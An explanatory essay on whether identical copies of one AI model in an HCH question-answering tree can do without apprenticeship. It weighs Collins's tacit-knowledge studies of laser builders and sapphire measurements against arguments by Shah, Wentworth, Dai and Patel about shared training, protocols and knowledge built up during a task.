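# Shared training as a common tacit background among copies of one model

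## What HCH is, and why human institutions rely on apprenticeship

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a hypothetical scheme for answering hard questions by dividing them among many copies of one person. A copy that receives a question can pass parts of it to further copies, which can do the same, and it uses their answers to put together its own. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, use HCH to think about what a very large amount of careful human thought could achieve. They also use it as a plan for systems in which an AI model takes the person's place, so that every copy has had exactly the same training. People in human institutions make up for their differences in training partly by working alongside one another, often for years. How far identical training can replace that contact is disputed.

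### The tree and its nodes

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would say if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best way he had to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

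The result is a tree. Each node is a copy that answers a question, and it can send subquestions, normally pieces of its own question, to further copies. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, gave the example of a mathematical conjecture. Hugh cannot prove it, but he could if he had three lemmas, so he asks for each of them separately. The copy asked for the first lemma finds that it needs three smaller ones and asks for those. Somewhere further down, a copy sees a proof at once and sends it back up. The process ends only because some copies answer without asking anything further. If every Hugh forwarded his question unchanged, the tree would be infinite and never produce an answer. Questions pass down the tree and answers pass back up, but nothing passes between branches. Vaniver noted that the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different places.

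Christiano's post sets no limit on how long a node may think, but later descriptions do. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, gives each worker fifteen minutes and treats HCH as the limiting case in which the number of calls to workers has no bound. In its worked example, 351 × 5019, the first worker can ask "What is 300 × 5019?", get the remaining part from other workers in the same way, and add the results. Each subquestion goes to a separate worker with a separate workspace.

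The limit is short mostly for practical reasons. A model that imitates a person has to learn from examples of that person at work. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he understood from Christiano that nobody could collect enough examples if each one took a month, so the simulated people work for a day. When Yudkowsky pressed him on what the tree would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of others like them, without anyone having the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and by his account Christiano found the name amusing but perhaps not unfair.

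Each node sees only its own question, partly because a worker with fifteen minutes cannot spend them reading the history of the whole problem. This restriction is also under test, since Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks whether "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who do not know the big picture can add up to the solution of a difficult problem. Pointers, which are references to stored data that a worker can open or pass on unread, partially relieve the restriction. They give a worker access to a book or a long list without anyone having to copy it into the question, though somebody still has to decide which pointers to send.

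Opinions differ widely on what such a tree could do. A commenter named cousin_it asked Christiano about a version with one day per person, ten queries each and ten levels, which comes to roughly a billion days of work. Christiano guessed that, with pointers allowed, it would be roughly able to "go from no calculus to general relativity", and said that most people were less optimistic. The reply was that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. Both remarks can be true, because the tree has an enormous amount of time in total but each member has only a day to learn anything.

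### Weights, context and message

All of this concerns copies of one human. Christiano also defined versions that someone could build, including HCHᴾ, in which a prediction algorithm P predicts what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. The dispute about apprenticeship concerns a tree in which every node is a separate run of the same language model.

Suppose one node has the task of repairing an invoicing program. It reads the files and finds, in an obscure part of one, that the program stores all amounts in pence. It then decides that the fault is in a single function, which totals an order after discounts, and asks a second copy to fix that function. The second copy has never seen the program, but it has the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training and are identical in every copy. From these it knows the programming language and the usual ways rounding goes wrong. It also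 has its context, which is everything it has read and written in its current run. At the start, this is only the first copy's message, with the faulty function attached.

If the message doesn't say that the amounts are in pence, the second copy may well assume pounds, round to two decimal places, and return a function that looks correct but produces wrong invoices. The first copy had this fact in its context and could have prevented the error with one more sentence, but only if it had realised that the fact needed stating.

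### Tacit knowledge

People have the same difficulty more severely, because they know much that they have never put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such know-how tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Tim Thornton's *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes Polanyi's example that we can recognize a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how.

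The phrase doesn't explain why we cannot tell. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied tacit knowledge since the early 1970s, distinguishes three reasons. Relational tacit knowledge, such as the unmentioned pence, is tacit "for no deep reason", Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Somebody is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. People can put this knowledge into words, at least a bit at a time.

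Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Polanyi's formula for balancing relates the curve a rider must steer to the speed and the angle of tilt. No human can ride by following it, though Collins thinks a robot with faster reactions might.

People acquire collective tacit knowledge by living in a society. Collins gives the example of cycling in traffic, in a passage from his 2010 book that Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge* reprints. A cyclist has to know how to catch a driver's eye at a junction, and the right way to do it differs between Amsterdam and Delhi. Collins thinks relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that nobody can at present foresee how to do this for collective knowledge. He also insists that the three kinds usually occur together in one activity and feel alike to someone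 who lacks them, because people learn each kind by spending time with someone who has it.

Collins would not apply the word "knowledge" to a machine, because machines do not share our social and intentional life. The argument about copies of a model does not depend on whether he is right, since it relies only on the looser notion of know-how that a system uses but has not put into words.

### The laser builders

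Collins's evidence that written instructions fall short comes from physics, where one might expect them to work best. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide (TEA) laser. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced it early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, several lasers could fit in one room, and someone who had already built one could assemble the simpler version in a few days.

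In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two government establishments and five university departments, that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He interviewed their members at some length, and later visited the five North American laboratories the technique had come from. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or did not.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The early articles served mainly to claim priority, and a member of Origin told him that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The laboratories that succeeded had all dealt with one that already had a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Of the twelve links that Collins traced, four involved people moving for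 a long period. Secondhand information did not help. Respondents twice described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the device. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins added that even with a successful and open informant, the learner was unlikely to succeed without extended contact, and sometimes did not succeed at all.

The visitors gained, in part, a working machine to copy, which the papers could not provide. They could copy even the features whose importance nobody had noticed. Early builders who imitated an existing laser gave their own a short top lead without knowing that its length mattered because of inductance. Thornton objects that this can hardly count as tacit knowledge if no one knew anything about the lead. That may be right about the term, but a builder working from a text that left out the lead had no reason to keep it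 short.

Contact also let builders phone or visit again with better questions when their first attempts failed, as they often did. And it could correct a false idea of what was difficult. One source laboratory supplied equations for the curved surfaces of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that believed this found the job impossible. Another British laboratory shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved six months and £2,000.

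They did not have the conversation, because they were competing. They also left some details out of their papers on purpose, and scientists admitted to answering visitors' questions truthfully while volunteering nothing. The study therefore shows how little the literature conveyed in practice, but it does not quite test how much a cooperative author could have conveyed.

A fairer test was under way when Collins wrote in 1974. An American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from a later article that gave scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, instructions for making a special tool and manufacturers' part numbers. The laboratory first telephoned the authors about the tolerances, and after the call it changed the electrode material from aluminium to graphite. In the 2010 book, again as Commoncog quotes it, Collins includes papers this detailed among those that were not sufficient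 by themselves, but the passage does not give the result of that attempt. The evidence that very full instructions are insufficient is therefore weaker than the evidence that the early papers were.

### The sapphire measurements

Open rivalry plays a smaller part in the other study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), which describes a measurement that one Russian group could make and that Western groups took about twenty years to repeat. A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away, and physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had long reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature, but no one outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷ before the summer of 1999.

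The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field and records how the ringing decays. Energy that escapes through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the reading, so a low reading can result from either poor technique or a poor crystal.

In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov returned to Glasgow in 1999, and in mid-June, after another week, the Glasgow group measured a Q above 10⁸. One of its members later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

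Collins lists what the Glasgow physicists learned by watching Checkhov. Their leader said that "the thing that we learned most of all was patience". They had been inclined to accept a value that recurred over a morning's runs, whereas Checkhov would go on for days, changing the settings by tiny amounts. He shortened each run by halving the two and a half hours that Glasgow spent pumping out the chamber, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. He hung the crystal on a very short suspension, so that the thread was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and draw off its energy. He adjusted the clamp again and again. He used fine Chinese silk instead of steel piano wire, and greased it either with a trace of lard left on the crystal by a thicker thread or by running the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found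 that it worked only for people with the right kind of skin.

Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues had mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where thread and crystal touch. It also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension, which a reader could easily take for a schematic. A reader could not learn from the book how much grease was enough, or that the suspension should be as short as drawn.

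The visits also gave the Glasgow group confidence in Checkhov. Between visits, the group spent three weeks on a piece of sapphire he had left behind, tried twenty different suspensions, and got no higher than 2 × 10⁷. Checkhov then found in the Moscow notebooks that this piece was not as good as he had said. The group still believed him because they had seen how he worked, and Collins argues that this trust kept them working on a task they might otherwise have abandoned.

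Collins found no sign that the Glasgow group lacked the deepest kind of tacit knowledge, which resembles fluency in a native language, because both groups already shared the same broad "language of science". Glasgow lacked what the Moscow group had accumulated in years of work on this one measurement. This is especially important for the comparison with copies of a model, because the groups' large common background did not make up for what Glasgow lacked.

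Personal contact was not the only possible route. An Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently replicated the Russian results with a tungsten wire, and an American group had measured high values in glass by a different method. Collins also believed that papers would be more useful if authors stated how many months and runs their first success took, and how many runs a new sample still takes, so that readers would know how long to persevere. It seems safest to conclude that personal contact saved the learners from having to rediscover a great deal, and that in the laser case nobody he met had managed without it.

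### From institutions to HCH

Like HCH, firms and research fields divide problems among people who each understand only a part, and they achieve things that none of their members could achieve alone. If Collins is right about how people pass on know-how, the division of labour explains only some of that success, so an HCH tree may not match it. Members of firms and research fields also spend long periods together, where they copy habits that nobody has explained and go back with a new question when the first answer did not work.

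A node in HCH has no apprenticeship. It receives a text, works for a day or for fifteen minutes, returns a text and stops. It cannot watch the node above it at work, and when its answer fails, the next attempt goes to a fresh copy that does not remember the first attempt. The success of human institutions may therefore be weak evidence about what HCH could do. Some reply that copies of one model need no apprenticeship, because training has already given each of them what an apprentice would have to learn.

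## The case that shared training takes the place of apprenticeship

The Glasgow physicists needed Checkhov because he had years of practice at a measurement they had never got to work, and the Moscow group's publications did not make up the difference. If he could have sent an exact duplicate of himself to Scotland, the duplicate would have needed no teaching. Copies of a model are duplicates of roughly this sort. Set out in full, the argument that they need no apprenticeship has two premises and a conclusion:

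1. Apprenticeship closes gaps in know-how between people whose histories differ.
2. Copies of one model have the same training history.
3. So there is no such gap between copies, and a tree of them loses nothing by having no apprenticeship.

People who think that a copy builds up the important knowledge during the task object to premise 2. They grant that the training was the same, but they count hours spent in a program's files as history that a fresh copy lacks. People who think that a common background is not enough object to premise 1. They argue that colleagues with very similar training still misread each other's notes and make conflicting plans, so contact must do something besides closing gaps in training.

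The argument is also limited, because it helps HCH only where training has supplied the know-how. Identical training gives the copies the same abilities, but it doesn't ensure that they are good at a task. If a model never learned how to hang a sapphire crystal, none of its copies will know how, and they will have no expert like Checkhov among them to learn from.

### Collins's three kinds, applied to copies

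Somatic knowledge is held in a person's body and brain, and its closest counterpart in a model is the skill held in the weights. People find this kind of knowledge very hard to pass on in writing. Commoncog quotes the tennis coach Timothy Gallwey, who warned that remembering the instruction for a stroke is not the same as remembering the stroke. He taught one beginner without the usual explanations, by hitting ten forehands and letting him imitate them. Copies of a model don't need a demonstration, because a model's sense that a line of code looks wrong is somewhere in its weights, and copying the weights copies that sense exactly, whether or not the model could describe it.

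Collective knowledge is harder to fit into this case, because Collins thinks people get it only by living in a society. A model has read much of what societies have written, and all its copies share the conventions it absorbed from that text. Where the text was thin, they share the same gaps. Commoncog reprints an example Collins takes from *Star Trek*, in which the android Data sees the steps of a dance once and repeats them perfectly. Collins finds this believable, but not the next part, where Data improvises well, because he thinks only someone with a place in society can tell a clever new step from a foolish one. Commoncog disagrees that this is out of reach for AI. But even if Collins is right, all the copies would lack this judgment in the same way, so the lack would limit what they can do and not how well they understand each other.

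Training text may not contain conventions that belong to a single workplace. Taiichi Ohno resisted writing down Toyota's production system for many years because he feared giving away the company's advantage. His book about it came out in Japanese in 1978 and in English in 1988. According to Commoncog, competitors did not widely adopt the system despite the book, and those who hired Toyota's experts could not reproduce it either, although new employees at Toyota picked it up quickly. A model that had read everything in print about Toyota would be in the same position as those competitors, and so would every copy of it.

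Whether copies of a model share a piece of relational knowledge depends on when it was learned. Besides secrecy and oversight, Commoncog lists two reasons why such knowledge goes unspoken: the owner may find it too laborious to spell out, or may be a bad teacher. None of these is an obstacle for anything the model learned before the task began. If it has picked up an unwritten trick for finding bugs, its copies have the trick too, however badly the model would explain it. But they lack anything one of them has learned since, such as the fact that the invoicing program stores amounts in pence. Most of the obstacles still apply to that later knowledge. Copies working towards the same end have little reason for secrecy, but one of them can still fail to notice what matters, and spelling things out still takes effort. According to Commoncog, researchers who study expert decision-making often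 need weeks or months to get an expert's knowledge into words.

This division helps the argument more than one might expect, because people can, with effort, put relational knowledge into words. If the copies already share the skills and conventions that can't be conveyed in writing, and lack only facts that can, then the text messages HCH allows might be all they need.

That holds only if everything a copy learns during a task is of the relational kind, which is doubtful. A copy that has worked on a difficult program for a long time may have acquired something like a feel for it, and may be no more able to write that down than a tennis player is to write down how to hit a forehand.

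### One instruction, three readers

Suppose the first copy in the invoicing example sends the faulty function with a one-line instruction: "Fix the rounding in the order total, and keep the change small." Suppose also that the firm has an unwritten rule that discounts always round in the customer's favour.

A competent programmer in her first week at a company does not know about the pence or the rule. She also isn't sure whether "small" means few lines of code, no effect on the rest of the program, or little of her time. If she had only the line, she would probably get something wrong. But she can ask the person at the next desk, and in six months she will no longer need to ask.

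A colleague who has maintained the program for years may need only the line. He knows about the pence, the rule, and what reviewers in this office accept as a small change. He differs from the author mainly in his habits. If he likes to rewrite bad functions from scratch, he may interpret "small" more generously than the author intended.

A copy of the author is likely to take "small" much as the author meant it, and it will lay out the code as the author would have. But it knows no more about this particular program than the new employee does, and it has nobody at the next desk to ask, so it will probably assume pounds, as before. Neither copy knows the rule about the customer's favour unless the first one came across it.

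So the copy already has what the new employee would take longest to learn about the author, but it has none of what the old colleague learned in the office. Because their weights are identical, the author can predict the copy's assumptions by asking what it would itself have assumed before it opened the files. It would have assumed pounds, and the second copy very likely will too. A human author can rarely predict a new employee's mistakes so well. But the author still has to think to ask the question, and it can easily overlook a fact that has become obvious to it during the work.

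### Shah's argument about protocols

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a post, which he described as an uncharitable rant, against the idea of aligning AI by dividing problems into pieces. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and expected it to have the same failings as real bureaucracies. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied with several differences between human and AI bureaucracies, one of which is a form of the argument from shared training.

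Shah argues that, for the same total effort in preparation, an AI bureaucracy can have a much more sophisticated protocol than a human organisation. In a human organisation every member has to learn the protocol by which they work together, so the effort grows in proportion to the number of people. In an AI bureaucracy one model fills every position, so the effort is the same whether there are ten positions or ten million. As a hypothetical example, a firm that gives each of its 1,000 employees one day of training uses 1,000 days in total, but each employee learns only what a person can learn in a day. If the firm could use those 1,000 days to prepare a single model, every copy would benefit from all of them.

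A protocol might specify how a node should phrase a subquestion, which assumptions it must state and what it should send back when it cannot answer. A rule that every message about quantities must give the units would have prevented the problem with the invoices. This makes Shah's version stronger than the bare claim that copies think alike, because a good protocol can also reduce the damage when one copy knows something that another does not. But it can only do so for omissions that someone foresaw, so the rule about units would not prompt a copy to mention the firm's unwritten rule about discounts.

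Shah thought copies would still need preparation. He wrote that a coalition of Rohins would do far better than a single one "as long as the Rohins had time to get familiar with a protocol" and adapt it to their needs. Someone still has to go through the equivalent of an apprenticeship, but copying spares the others from repeating it. Shah was also less hopeful about the messages between copies, since he thought it hard to explain a solution even to a copy of himself.

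Wentworth replied, "This one I buy", but added that if this difference was going to be the main reason something like HCH would outperform existing institutions, it should be more central to the proposals, and testing it on humans should be a high priority. He credited Ought with work that roughly fit this description and said he knew of nobody else doing any.

Although he agreed, he said later in the exchange that he was still moderately sceptical when he tried to picture this in practice. He thought a group of Johns would do fine, mainly because they would not end up using very many Johns, and he expected a small team of them to do much better than he could alone.

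The condition seems fair, but it is awkward to meet. An experiment could drill one group of volunteers in an elaborate protocol and compare them with a group given only a simple one. That would show whether good protocols help short, separate contributions add up to something. It would not test the saving Shah described, because the volunteers would have different histories and each would have to learn the protocol separately. A bad result would still count heavily against his argument, since drilling copies easily is of little use if drilling does not help.

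### Shared aims and cheap labour

The computer engineer Wei Dai gave Wentworth two other reasons not to reason from human institutions to HCH. Real people have different interests and values, even if most of them are consciously trying to help. They are also expensive, so institutions limit how many they use, whereas a tree of copies could add more coordinators at little expense. These two reasons and the claim about know-how all start from the fact that the nodes are copies, but any one of them could be false while the others hold.

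Dai based the point about values on economics. The theories that explain why large firms exist, or why monopolies do harm, depend on the participants wanting different things, and he argued that most of the inefficiency would vanish if they all wanted the same things. Wentworth drew a different lesson from economics, that a major limit on organisations is the difficulty of working out who or what contributed to a result. He had worked at startups of about twenty people where hardly anyone tried to take undue credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

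Another participant in the thread described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates were honest and trusted each other, yet they spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends, because they found it hard to know how much an outing was worth to someone else. They then switched to a charge of one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease, which solved this problem and ended most of the negotiating. Identical training would not have given them this information, because it depended on each person's circumstances that week.

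Extra labour doesn't fill this kind of gap by itself. Dai suggested that "detailed and costly" work need not be a big problem for a tree that in theory has unlimited free labour, and he is right that extra copies could write longer explanations or go back over the files, but they would need a reason to look. A thousand more copies that receive only the discount function will still assume pounds. Dai, who was sceptical of HCH overall, thought Wentworth had not explained why shared values and free labour together would not overcome the problems of human organisations. Part of the answer may be that neither gives a worker facts that only another worker has seen.

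### Patel on copied workers

In January 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the boldest version of the claim about know-how in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines firms staffed and managed entirely by AIs that can do basically anything a human can. Such a firm could run a million copies of its best engineer "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". It could also spend far more on training that engineer than any firm spends on a person, because it would spread the cost over thousands of copies. His argument, which is almost exactly premise 1, is that human learning is slow because "biological brains don't allow information to be copy-pasted", so people spend years or decades teaching each other what their jobs require.

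Patel extends the idea from individuals to teams. A firm could copy a small group that has worked well together and put the copies to work on a thousand projects. That might avoid the problem Toyota's competitors had, since hiring one expert leaves behind the people whose habits fitted his. But copying a team of AI workers would mean copying what each member had in its context as well as the weights, whereas the nodes of an HCH tree start with only a message in context.

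Patel doesn't rely on shared training to convey what copies learn after they separate. He imagines a central AI, "mega-Sundar", named after Google's chief executive, that keeps reabsorbing what its copies have learned. It does so through summaries, changes to its weights, and "shared latent representations", meaning the models' internal states in place of text. He expects this to leave almost no miscommunication. HCH allows only text, and Patel himself wonders in a footnote whether firms would want to keep something like it, because having to compress a thought into a few symbols can turn it into a useful insight.

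Patel also expects the copies to stop being identical, as firms run smaller, specialised versions of the central AI. He suspects that these will differ mainly in function, "tacit knowledge, and complex skills", because such things take up a lot of a model's capacity. Plain facts take up little, so all the versions could keep them. The specialists would then share facts but differ in the know-how that is hard to write down, which the argument about apprenticeship assumes they share. Premise 2 therefore does not hold for such a firm. Patel put the chance that his picture was roughly right at 25%, so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out theory.

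Some of the essay's readers raised problems that shared know-how would not solve. One pointed out that a firm with a fixed budget can give all of it to one agent or divide it among several, leaving each with less to think with. Because communication between agents always uses some of the budget, the firm would often do better with one agent unless it was in a hurry. Another noted that a mistake in one copy would be in all of them.

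The most damaging reply came from Patel (2025) himself, in a June essay on how soon AI will transform the economy. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing detailed notes for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. He says nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. But he thought users could teach a language model only by writing better instructions.

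He had noticed the problem in his own work. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs, then improved in response to his rewrites. By the end of the session it had picked up the subtleties of his style, but it lost all of this when the session ended. A coding assistant that periodically compressed its session into a summary would sometimes undo an optimisation that had been hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

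The saxophone comparison is unfair to HCH in one respect. Patel's students are different children who all start as beginners, whereas copies of a model that had learned the saxophone in training would all be able to play. The comparison still fits whatever training left out. The session with the essay is a better example of that, because no amount of shared training would have included Patel's reactions to those paragraphs.

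Replying to the June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought Patel had overstated how differently people and models learn. People mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, and a model could do the same through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Models were worse at judging their own work and needed many more examples, but Greenblatt regarded these as differences of degree. He also thought that a lack of on-the-job learning was not what limited models on most useful tasks. In software engineering, they were failing to match people who had only three hours, usually because they were confused or poor at acting on their own. He was writing in mid-2025, and models can now manage much longer tasks. If he was right, though, missing local knowledge may matter less over the short time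 an HCH node works than over the months an employee spends in a firm.

A commenter who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027* described a way to move such knowledge into the weights. Every week, and eventually every day, developers would run another round of training that included data from the model's work in the real world. Copies started after each round would share what earlier ones had learned. This would help a firm that runs for years, but not a tree that has to finish its work between two rounds, because its nodes all run on the weights they started with.

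In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still counted the ability to share knowledge across copies as one of AI's key future advantages, but thought people were underrating how much of most jobs depends on skills specific to a company or situation. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her recent work had involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that it isn't worth building separate training for every such task when a human worker can simply pick it up.

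One answer is to make the training cheap enough to be worthwhile. A critic of Patel's views suggested that firms could specialise a general model in stages, first for legal work, then for one country's law, then for a single firm and even for a department. That would put much local know-how into the weights, but the departments would then be running different models. Questions sent from one department to another would again go to workers with different training.

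## The case that the missing knowledge is built up during the task

Even if every department of a firm ran the same model, the copies might not share the knowledge that matters most for their work. People who take this view think that a worker learns most of what a job requires by doing that particular job. Earlier training doesn't contain this knowledge because the job had not yet begun.

The way current models work partly supports this view. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the weights and the context as two very large memories with no pathway between them, and compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person cannot form lasting new memories.

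### Facts, decisions and a feel for the problem

People who argue this way have different kinds of knowledge in mind. In the invoicing example, the first copy's context contains facts it has observed, such as that the program stores amounts in pence. It also contains decisions, such as blaming the discount function, perhaps after ruling out the tax table. The copy may also have a feel for the problem that it has not put into words. After reading two hundred functions by the same careless programmer, it might go straight to the faulty line in the next one without being able to say why.

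A successor would have a different difficulty with each. It can find out about the pence by opening the same file. The files don't show which ideas the first copy rejected, so the successor may well investigate the tax table again. To get the same feel for the program, it might have to read all two hundred functions. Copies have an advantage over people here, because two copies should get much the same feel from the same text and two programmers might not, but a successor saves no time if it has to read everything its predecessor read.

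### Shah's forecast for the relay

Shah's argument about protocols is one of the better reasons to expect a lot from copies, but an earlier forecast of his favours the other side. Ought was planning a relay in which people would work one after another on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems for programmers. Each person would have a few minutes and their predecessors' notes. Before anyone had played, Shah wrote that one of the puzzles seemed nearly impossible with ten minutes each, because explaining things is difficult. He thought explaining was hard "even between two copies of me", when one knew the answer and the other didn't, and far harder between different people.

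The relay went much as he had feared. He had predicted that it would take more than fifty times as long as he would need alone, or over 250 hours of work, which is 1,500 people at ten minutes each. His intuitive model even implied that the group would never finish unless it included an expert who could solve the whole puzzle in under ten minutes. He didn't fully trust this model, because he couldn't picture the clever strategies that players might develop over time. He was more hopeful about a puzzle that takes one person 45 minutes, since someone could explain its solution in less than ten. But he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the notes and work out the answer independently.

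Most of what Shah's second copy is missing is the conclusions the first copy reached during the task about which approach works, which ones fail, and why. The first copy could state all of them given enough time, but ten minutes is too short for a player to read such an explanation, understand it and add something new.

The same author therefore supports both positions without contradiction. A protocol is the same for every puzzle, so one round of preparation can teach it to all the copies before any of them starts, but that preparation cannot include the solution to a particular puzzle, which does not exist until somebody finds it. The forecast also implies that shared training helps. If explaining something to a stranger takes much longer than explaining it to a copy, the difference is the time that shared training saves, and the remaining time is spent conveying what the copy's predecessor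 learned during the task.

Shah also said he would have been significantly more optimistic with thirty minutes per person, even on a somewhat harder problem. More time helps because a node that has time *T* and needs time *c* to catch up with what others have done has *T* − *c* left for new work. Shared training reduces *c*, because nobody has to explain the programming language or the usual methods. But *c* tends to grow as the work advances, and once it reaches *T*, the next node adds nothing.

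Adding more nodes does not help at that point. Shah had listed size among the advantages of an AI bureaucracy. If each agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of training on the bureaucracy's own answers approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, far larger than any human one. Wentworth objected that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if a larger group of people with fifteen minutes each does at least slightly better than a smaller group.

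### Ten people with one design

An engineer in the discussion of Wentworth's post gave a different reason to doubt that short contributions add up. He agreed that ten people can design a better and more complex product than any one of them could alone. But he had been on many such teams, and in his experience the ten had to explain things to each other constantly, until their understandings of the task overlapped heavily. He thought a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time would ruin the project, because none of them would understand their own part well enough to do it.

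He blamed this on leaky abstractions. An abstraction is a simplified description that lets people use something without knowing how it works inside. Joel Spolsky's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) uses the example of TCP, the protocol that delivers data in the right order over an unreliable network. Spolsky compares it to a company that transports actors to Hollywood. When a crashed UFO blocks a highway in Nevada, the company sends the actors through Arizona, and the directors in California notice only that they arrive a little late. The directors can ignore the route until the delay matters to them, but then they have to learn about the road to understand why filming has fallen behind.

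In his last job, the engineer often sketched algorithms, added up the gains and losses in signal strength between a transmitter and a receiver, read specification sheets for lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the users needed. He wasn't the best person for any of these tasks, and he said he wasn't even very good at them. He did them because changing the algorithm is sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a laser, and a problem with a chip may go away once someone realises that the team had slightly misunderstood what the users needed.

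He was not very good at them, which means that his contribution came from being one person with information about all the parts. Copies of a capable model might all be excellent with lasers and algorithms, but a copy that receives only the laser question has no reason to think about the algorithm. The copy with the discount function is in the same position. A clearer layout, with no change to the arithmetic, might have satisfied the customer who complained about an invoice, but the copy never sees the complaint.

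A longer message would help if the sender knew what to include. On the engineer's teams, people often discovered which fact mattered only when they ran into trouble, and by then someone else had it. The missing knowledge he has in mind is mainly facts and decisions, including how to divide the work, a decision that in his experience often looks unwise in retrospect.

Wentworth gives an example from his own work in which a product designer who knows what she wants but little about programming works with an engineer who can program but doesn't understand what she wants. He had seen a designer who was also a fluent programmer, and who knew the company's code, do far better than such a pair. Training could make every copy a good designer and a fluent programmer, but one copy would still have to learn what this designer wants and what is in this company's code, and pass that on to the others.

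Still, people do divide large projects successfully. In *How to partition teams to move fast?*, a debate about how to divide engineering teams, one participant accepts that narrow connections between teams make them much less efficient but thinks they let the teams work in parallel. Another replies that anyone who directs more than ten people has to split the work somehow. Early SpaceX divided its work into structures, avionics, propulsion and launch, and a building project has separate contractors for the foundations, plumbing and electrics. Wentworth himself counted production lines and competitive markets as good divisions, but he objected that many problems do not divide well and that a single indivisible part can spoil a scheme that relies on dividing everything.

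Builders can separate plumbing from electrics because they have put up many buildings. A model may have learned such customary divisions in training, and all its copies would then agree on them. This is a real advantage of shared training, but it probably helps least with a product nobody has built before, where whoever divides the work has to guess which parts will affect each other.

### Christiano and the "wide" state

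Christiano had dealt with a similar worry in 2018, in the comments under Yudkowsky's critique of his proposal. A commenter compared the nodes to the alchemists in an old blog post, whose lifespans limited their thinking, although they partly overcame this by distilling their insights for the next generation. The commenter thought the limits would be far worse if each had thirty minutes to think instead of thirty years. A week might be enough, however, because catching up could take a day or two, leaving the rest for progress.

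A less hopeful comment in the same exchange supposed that catching up might take the whole week. The argument depended on the size of a process's state, meaning everything the process has to keep in order to continue. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution to a problem with linear constraints, has a compact state. It fits in one table of numbers, so a worker can carry out a step and pass the table to the next worker. Other searches have a "wide" state, which includes the present position, the places already visited and earlier judgements about where to look. The commenter expected creative work in science and engineering to have a wide state that does not compress easily. Each scientist would then spend the week digesting everything so far and vanish without having advanced the work.

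The commenter also gave the example of a program that searches for a good move in a game. It can give each line of play to a separate worker, provided that nothing learned about one line helps with another. If it does help, the workers need links across the search tree as well as up and down. AlphaGo, which plays Go, got its intuition about positions from a neural network that was trained only between games, so every worker could have the same intuition from the start. But one could imagine a better program that refined its intuition during a game as it explored different lines. The commenter thought separate workers could not do this without links between them.

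This is close to the difference between weights and context. AlphaGo's intuition was fixed before the game, like a model's training, and could be copied effortlessly. The imagined program would learn something from the game it was playing, and a worker on another line would not have that knowledge. The example includes all three kinds of content, since the places visited are facts, the judgements about where to look are decisions, and the refined intuition is a feel.

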